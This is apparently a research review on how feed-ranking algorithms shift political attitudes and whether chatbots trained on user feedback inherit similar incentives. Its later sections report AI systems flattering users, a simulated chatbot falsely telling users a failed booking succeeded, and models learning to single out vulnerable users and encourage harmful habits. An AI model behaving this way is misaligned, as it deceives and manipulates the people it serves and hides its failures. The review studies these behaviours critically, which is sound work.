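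According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had called the findings more nuanced than Meta suggests. They also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defence of what they wrote, but it doesn't help readers who want to know what Facebook's ranking does in an ordinary month.

It also shows the limits of the collaboration, which Wagner called "independence by permission". Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, but it had no duty to register changes to its algorithm the way the academics had registered their plans.

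### Less hostility, or more

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's algorithm in place and changed the position of hostile political posts. They used a language model to score political posts on eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

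Participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed before they saw it. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for a week.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that fitted the person's politics. The researchers placed short surveys in the feed during the study and asked people about the other party the day after it ended.

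| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, 0–100, the day after | +2.1 (95% CI 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, 0–100, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
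| Sadness, 0–100, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both confidence intervals for the day after come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are much stronger. If hostile posts had no effect, each experiment would have a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and the chance of both would be 1 in 1,600. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience on X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

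The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the rise in partisan animosity in the United States. But that rise has lasted, whereas they measured the effect a day after the treatment, and the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the final survey. The two-degree change might last for years if the treatment continued, or it might fade as people got used to the new feed.

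Before the treatment, participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 (10.6%) were hostile. The first treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about four, yet their effects on warmth were similar in size. The added posts may have had a larger effect per post because they all came from the reader's own side. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ severalfold.

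The re-ranking did not significantly change time on X, likes or reposts. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that a platform could show less hostility without losing much engagement, though they accept that a larger study might find a small loss. They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. But political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, so the researchers think X's ranking probably already amplifies hostile posts. Among the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected, the engagement-ranked ones were more hostile than the newest ones, which supports this view.

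This experiment shows that the content of a feed can change how people feel about the other party. It doesn't measure the effect of X's own ranking, because every participant's feed used that ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. In a first survey, about 76% said they already used the algorithmic For You feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. In total, 4,965 people finished.

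Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they started with. Each group of switchers has a comparison group of people who started on the same feed and kept it. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers for political views mean a shift toward conservative positions.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
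|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Believing that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

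The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect of switching to the algorithmic feed is 0.04 to 0.21. An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among those who switched, 25% considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

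None of these changes affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

#### What the algorithm promoted

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organizations accounted for 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27% and 22%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán suggests that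 more radical voices fill the gap when the algorithm silences traditional media.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thinks the rightward shift is a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political content on X at the time was conservative. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects also depend on what a platform's owner wants. They ran the experiment after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study they cite found that Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content, so Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation.

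#### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off does not change people's political attitudes because they have already started following accounts it showed them. Those accounts still appear when they return to a chronological feed.

Their data fit this. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. In the smaller group who ran the extension, conservative accounts then supplied 60% more of the posts in the chronological feeds of those who had switched. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no significant effect on whom people followed.

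But the difference between 11.7% and 8.0% is about ten people, since the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only about 280 people in each group. It's also too small to explain the change in attitudes. If the whole 0.12 SD came from the extra 3.7% who followed a conservative account, they would have had to move by an average of more than three standard deviations, which is implausible. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added others, but most of the shift probably came from posts that the algorithm recommended directly.

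Those posts disappear as soon as someone goes back to the chronological feed, so the accounts people follow can't fully explain why switching the algorithm off has no effect. A simpler explanation may be that people who have changed their mind about Zelensky don't usually change it back just because they stop seeing posts about him.

The evidence that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing two groups of people. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been the direct test. The 24% who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

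Noncompliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension recorded 89% compliance among those who ran it. Participants who ignored their assignment could have hidden an effect of turning the algorithm off, but they could not have created an effect of turning it on.

### Whether the null results come from small samples

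A null result can simply mean that the researchers recruited too few people. To check, we can calculate the smallest effect that each experiment could reliably detect. With $n$ people per group and an outcome measured in standard deviations, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to do so four times in five:

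$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\ \text{SD}.$$

The table applies this to each comparison, assuming that Guess and Piccardi split their samples about evenly. It converts Piccardi's results to standard deviations by assuming a standard deviation of 20 points on the feeling scale.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest detectable effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
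| Guess, Facebook | 11,500 | 0.04 SD | under 0.03 SD on affective polarization |
| Guess, Instagram | 10,500 | 0.04 SD | no significant effect |
| Gauthier, switching off | 1,880 | 0.09 SD | 0.02 SD on policy views |
| Gauthier, switching on | 600 | 0.16 SD | 0.12 SD on policy views |
| Piccardi, fewer hostile posts | 360 | 0.21 SD | about 0.11 SD on warmth |
| Piccardi, more hostile posts | 265 | 0.24 SD | about 0.12 SD on warmth |

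Sample size doesn't explain the null results, since the largest experiment found no effect and the smallest ones found effects. If the chronological feed had moved attitudes on Facebook by 0.12 SD, Guess and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it, because that is about nine standard errors. On X, the null result for switching the algorithmic feed off has a p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD. This rules out a shift back toward liberal positions even a third as large as the conservative shift from switching the feed on.

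The positive results raise the opposite concern, because all three are smaller than the effects the experiments could reliably detect by the formula. But the formula overstates the smallest detectable effect here, because both teams surveyed people before and after the treatment, and accounting for people's earlier answers and characteristics removes a lot of noise. The published intervals imply that Gauthier and colleagues could detect effects as small as about 0.12 SD when switching the algorithm on, and that Piccardi and colleagues could detect effects as small as about 2.8 points in their first experiment and 3.3 in their second. Piccardi and colleagues had planned for better precision, based on a pilot with 70 people.

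When an experiment is only just large enough to detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too high. Suppose that showing people fewer hostile posts warms their feelings by 1 point on average, and the standard error is also 1 point. An estimate must reach about 2 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least about twice the true effect. The X experiments are good evidence that ranking can change political attitudes, but the true effects may well be smaller than the published ones.

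### Why the results differ

Guess and colleagues only took people off an algorithm they had been using. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they also found no effect on political attitudes. The two studies' results differ only because Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching the algorithm on, which the Facebook experiment didn't do. By 2020 Facebook had been ranking its feed for years, so hardly anyone was left who wasn't already using the algorithm.

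But direction can't explain everything, because Piccardi's participants were also used to the algorithm, and removing hostile posts warmed their feelings within a week. A more likely reason for the null result on Facebook is that the chronological feed showed people less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content, and these changes could push attitudes in opposite directions.

The results also depend on which attitudes the researchers measured. In the Facebook and X experiments, switching between feeds in either direction had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found their effects on current issues, and they suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to move in a few weeks. People's views on the investigations into Trump may have been less settled because the investigations were still new in 2023. Views on guns and the minimum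 wage may be more settled, which could explain why slanted videos about them barely moved opinions in the YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues. But Piccardi's experiment did change feelings about the other party, so those feelings can move when the treatment targets them directly.

A measure of polarization can also miss a shift to the right. If Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a 100-point scale of conservatism, and both averages rise by 3 points, the gap is still 40. This would help reconcile the studies if X's algorithm had moved everyone, but less so if it had moved only Republicans and independents, because the gap between the parties would then grow.

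X and Facebook also differ in how much politics people see. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but about half of the first 100 posts in Gauthier's algorithmic feeds. The two teams may have defined political posts differently, but a gap that large means any change to the ranking of political posts affects far more of what an X user sees. If this explains the different results, the effect on most platforms should be closer to the Facebook result than the X result. Gauthier and colleagues say researchers need more evidence on the effects of switching on an algorithm elsewhere.

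Timing is the hardest of these explanations to test. The Facebook experiment took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people were hearing about politics everywhere and Meta was making emergency changes. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited during a campaign, in July and August 2024, and still found an effect, so a campaign doesn't by itself prevent a feed from changing attitudes. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues more broadly in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate the 2020 experiments because those feeds no longer exist. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in summer 2021, under pressure from TikTok, so the Instagram result was already out of date when the paper came out in 2023.

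Most of the disagreement between Guess and Gauthier seems to me to come from the direction of the switch (turning the algorithm on or off) and the choice of questions. The amount of politics on each platform probably explains some of the rest. An experiment that switched X's algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for another seven, asking about both current issues and the other party, could separate the effects of direction and question choice. Repeating it on other platforms would show how much the platform matters.

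### What ranking does to the posts people write

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people and left the rest of the platform alone, so the treatment and control groups read posts by the same authors. If engagement ranking has led those authors to write differently, it has changed the posts in both groups' feeds, and comparing the groups can't detect that change.

To make this precise, let $Y(f, s)$ be the average attitude of people who read feed $f$ when the available posts are $s$. The feed is either algorithmic ($A$) or chronological ($C$). The posts are either those people write on a platform that ranks by engagement ($s_1$) or those they would write if it didn't ($s_0$). Then

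$$Y(A,s_1) - Y(C,s_0) = \underbrace{Y(A,s_1) - Y(C,s_1)}_{\text{what the experiments measure}} + \underbrace{Y(C,s_1) - Y(C,s_0)}_{\text{the effect through supply}}.$$

Suppose that 5% of posts on a platform would be hostile if it didn't rank them. Engagement ranking rewards hostile posts, so people write more of them until they are 10% of all posts. Ranking also shows people hostile posts more often, so they make up 12% of what people see. An experiment that gives some users an unranked feed compares 12% with 10%, but the full effect of ranking is the difference between 12% and 5%. If attitudes change in proportion to exposure, the experiment detects only two sevenths of the effect.

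People do seem to learn from what gets rewarded. Brady and colleagues (2021, *Science Advances*) found that social media users whose posts expressing moral outrage got more likes and shares went on to express more outrage. Clementson applies this idea to ranking in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026). He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which people who post gradually learn which messages spread. If so, ranked feeds could have little short-term effect on individual readers, as on Facebook, and still seriously damage the information available to everyone.

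Munger goes further and argues that the feedback audiences give to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. In his view, producers are either addicted to the feedback or media companies that follow the platforms' numbers to make money. He thinks looking for effects on individual users is a habit left over from the study of broadcasting. Milli and colleagues raise the same limitation of the Facebook experiment more cautiously, as a possibility it couldn't test. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio built an economic model of a related loop, in which users' actions and a post's visibility affect each other. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

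The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence on how large the effect is. Brady's work is about feedback from other users, which depends only partly on ranking. A model can show that the loop is possible, but not how strong it is on a real platform. Piccardi's finding that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts suggests that ranking may reward people more for writing about politics than for being hostile. Politicians, activists and newspapers also had reasons to provoke people long before feeds existed.

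The effect could also be beneficial. If a platform showed everyone fewer hostile posts, the people who write them would get less attention and might write fewer. Piccardi's experiment couldn't detect this, because the people writing hostile posts had no way to notice that a few hundred readers had stopped seeing them. Its two-point effect may therefore understate what the same change would do across all of X.

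To measure the effect through supply, a platform would have to randomly assign different rankings to whole communities, such as countries or groups of users who mostly interact with each other, and then compare what people in each community write. Meta's emergency measures applied to far more people than any of these experiments, but the company introduced them during a disputed election, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other events.

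Experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts come a little closer, because someone who leaves Facebook avoids both the ranking and the posts it rewards. Gauthier and colleagues cite two. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. But deactivation removes much more than the ranking and those posts, and people who leave still live among others who stayed.

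## Whether chatbots inherit the incentives of recommender systems

Recommender systems select from existing posts, whereas chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models to write a new reply to each message. But chatbot companies also collect users' reactions and can use them to shape later replies. If those reactions carry enough weight, a chatbot could learn to please people much as a feed learns to hold their attention.

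### The two loops

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and the training makes highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Roughly,

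$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the user's message, $y$ is the reply, $r_k$ is the rating from signal $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that signal.

ChatGPT's training looks like X's engagement formula in that it uses people's reactions, but users' approval is only one of several signals in the training, while every term in X's formula is a predicted user reaction. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the training signals.

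| | Recommender system (Twitter/X) | Chatbot (ChatGPT in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company logs | Likes, replies, reposts, follows, clicks | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two replies, usage patterns |
| What it rewards | Predicted reactions of the user | Correctness, helpfulness, safety, following the rules, users' approval |
| How often the model changes | Continuously | Five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year |
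| Who gets the change | Everyone, but each user's history changes their own ranking | Everyone, though memory and personal instructions change the replies |

A chatbot's training loop is much slower than a recommender system's. A like on X can affect the user's feed soon afterwards. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT can't change the model until OpenAI trains the next version, and by then it is mixed with many other people's ratings.

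Chatbots can also adapt to a person without further training, because the earlier conversation and any saved memories are part of the model's input. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news item from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes research which found that models mirrored a user's beliefs more only if they could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation. Shomik Jain, who led the work, warned that people who talk to a model for a long time and start to outsource their thinking may end up in an echo chamber.

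### Ratings and A/B tests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess her business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on all signals other than the thumbs-up and has a 60% chance of getting a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.7 and has a 90% chance. If the weight on a thumbs-up is 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.92 to 0.88. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10. The order flips at a weight of one third. Since the training data and the users are the same in both cases, a company could raise the weight past one third without noticing the effect.

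Thumbs data still has some use, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user may like a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Companies also use people's reactions after training, in A/B tests. A company gives a new version to a small random group, compares that group's ratings and usage with everyone else's, and decides whether to launch. An A/B test doesn't alter the model and leads only to a yes-or-no decision, so each test has very little influence on the model.

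To see how little, suppose that each new version changes how often people return by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the company launches only versions that raise it. The average gain per test is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(d,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

If changes in flattery have a correlation of 0.3 with changes in return, each test raises flattery by about 0.12 standard deviations on average. The random part of the change is about six times as large, so nobody would notice the increase in a single test. But the average increase is always in the same direction, so after 50 tests it adds up to about 6 standard deviations, while the random changes partly cancel and come to about 5. This assumes that the changes add up and that nobody is watching for flattery. Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders had a similar problem, picking up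 long-term effects because a selection step kept the best performers.

Whether chatbots inherit these incentives depends on what their developers measure. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software.

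Whether users return is a better measure than how long they stay, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, temptation can prolong a visit but doesn't bring the user back. However, people may also return to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to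 OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the shift larger. This was an early assessment, and several things changed at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

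Before OpenAI launched the new model, its automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the signals from users were positive. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The people who made the decision gave users' immediate reactions more weight than their own colleagues' judgement, much as a feed that ranks by engagement automatically favours whatever users react to.

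OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode is the best evidence that a deployed chatbot can drift in this way, partly because the company admitted it. But it ended within days. The update reached everyone at once, so users could compare their experiences, which is much harder when each person sees a different feed.

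### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training chatbots on user feedback could produce behavior less obvious than flattering everyone. Carroll had also led the work on simulated recommenders that moved users' tastes around a circle.

They started with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They did this in four settings:

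- In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, rated the chatbot well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, an attempt to book failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, got advice that left out the drawbacks.
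- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else normal advice.

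A model can get more thumbs-up by treating users differently. Suppose that 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and the other two only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets 2, but one that can tell the groups apart gets all 100. OpenAI can train a single model for everyone and still have it treat people differently, because its replies depend on what each person writes.

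The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely helped, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference after training, and they showed none at all when 2% of users were vulnerable.

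The researchers simulated these users and wrote the rules for what they would reward, much as in the recommender simulations where users were easy to polarize. The descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues found the same pattern without these hints. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the training looked only one or two steps ahead because training on up to ten steps was unstable. So the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward bad advice, but not how many real users do.

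Later evidence makes that condition look fairly realistic. A broadly similar signal went into training the GPT-4o update released the following spring. At about the same time as the simulated study, Wen and colleagues found that training on ratings from real people could make models better at misleading those people into rating wrong answers as correct. Williams and colleagues regard this as a harder case because a model usually knows nothing about the person rating it. Nobody appears to have shown that training has led a deployed chatbot to single out vulnerable users.

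### Advice that takes the user's side

Users may reward flattery because they can't recognize it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common flattery is and how it affects people.

Researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others 11,587 prompts of three kinds, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The second kind came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The third kind described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the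 models endorsed 47% of them.

The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be an average of the three figures, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because they were chosen for having verdicts against the poster, which made the human rate zero. The Reddit figure therefore depends on how the posts were selected, but the result held up when the researchers replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid crowdworkers.

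Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the consequences. In the first two, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

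| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. Many called it objective or fair. Telling them the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its effects. Making its tone more neutral didn't protect them either.

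These are large effects for a single conversation, but the chatbots in the comparison group disapproved of what people had done. The study included no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. That matters less for the comparison with real products, because the sycophantic model in the live chat endorsed people about as often as commercial models do.

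The effect on willingness to repair was also much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, at about half a point. Apart from one exploratory measure, these results are people's answers to questions about what they would do. That measure used messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among participants who received the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one. Nobody checked whether participants reconciled with the other person.

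The finding on people's intention to return is the most relevant to incentives. If people return more to a chatbot that tells them they are right, a company that tracks return visits will see sycophancy as an improvement. The experiment measured only intentions, so it doesn't show how much more people would return over months.

### How a careful person could spiral

The Human Line Project has documented nearly 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left someone convinced of something outlandish, such as having made a great mathematical discovery. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. By late 2025, press reports had linked such cases to at least 14 deaths. A list of cases can't show how common this is or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

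*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model, with no human participants, to examine whether delusional spiraling could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

A user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each round:

1. She tells the chatbot an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
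2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$, it replies sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it reports one of the two at random.
4. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind.

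Because the evidence is right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, each report multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure of something false, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more reports for the false side than for the true one, since $1.5^{12} \approx 130$. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is about $(0.4/0.6)^{12}$, or 0.8%.

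In simulations of 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, $\pi$, a user talking to a fully sycophantic chatbot became 99% sure of a false claim 50% of the time. If her first opinion happens to be wrong, the chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to repeat it, and the cycle continues. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, she became 99% sure of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

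Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose vaccines are safe, a user says they are dangerous, and each item of evidence has a 40% chance of suggesting danger. An impartial chatbot gives her evidence of danger 40% of the time. A chatbot that has two items and accurately reports whichever one suits her does so $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time. Her belief then tends to move further from the truth even though every report is accurate.

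The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She does much better, but at moderate levels of sycophancy (0.1 to 0.5) she still reaches false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Sycophancy is harder for her to detect in a chatbot that only selects among true facts than in one that makes things up.

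That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The informed user correctly understands how the chatbot works, so when she is 99% sure of something, she is right about 99% of the time. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, her chance of becoming 99% sure of a false claim therefore can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%. A difference that small can still be statistically significant in 10,000 simulations. It would matter for a product with a billion users, as Chandra and colleagues argue, but the model produces large effects only when the user believes the chatbot is impartial.

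Many real users probably do. The model also leaves out things that would protect a person, such as friends, doctors and newspapers, since the chatbot is her only source of evidence, as well as things that would make the situation worse. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, and continued anyway.

### Loneliness and dependence

Long conversations could also harm people who hold no strange beliefs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and had them use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and in whether people talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI.

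The result that got the most attention is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But usage time wasn't randomized, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots for longer. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start only partly deals with this.

The randomized differences were small. After adjusting for time spent, voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 SD. Talking about personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open conversation did (0.03 points) but less dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but everyone had a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop equally well.

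All four outcomes come from questionnaires. Time spent comes from usage data, which do show an effect of design. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. The average participant was near the bottom of the scales for dependence and problematic use after the first week, so this study provides little evidence about people with a serious problem.

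Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger experiment that varied the chatbot's warmth directly. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while the least was cold and formal. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

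At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. But people with the warm versions reported more sadness at the end of conversations and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, both by 6 points. Moderate warmth had the largest effects, and too much put people off. The warm versions weren't rated more helpful and made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

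The researchers describe this as wanting a thing more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing it, based on how their answers changed over the month. Some people would show it by chance, because answers fluctuate from week to week. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern.

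Almost all of this evidence is self-reported too. The one behavioural test let people say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. Overall, the rate didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold versions, though moderately warm ones got the most goodbyes. People who had used the chatbot for a month were more likely to say goodbye than those in a separate study who had used it once, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

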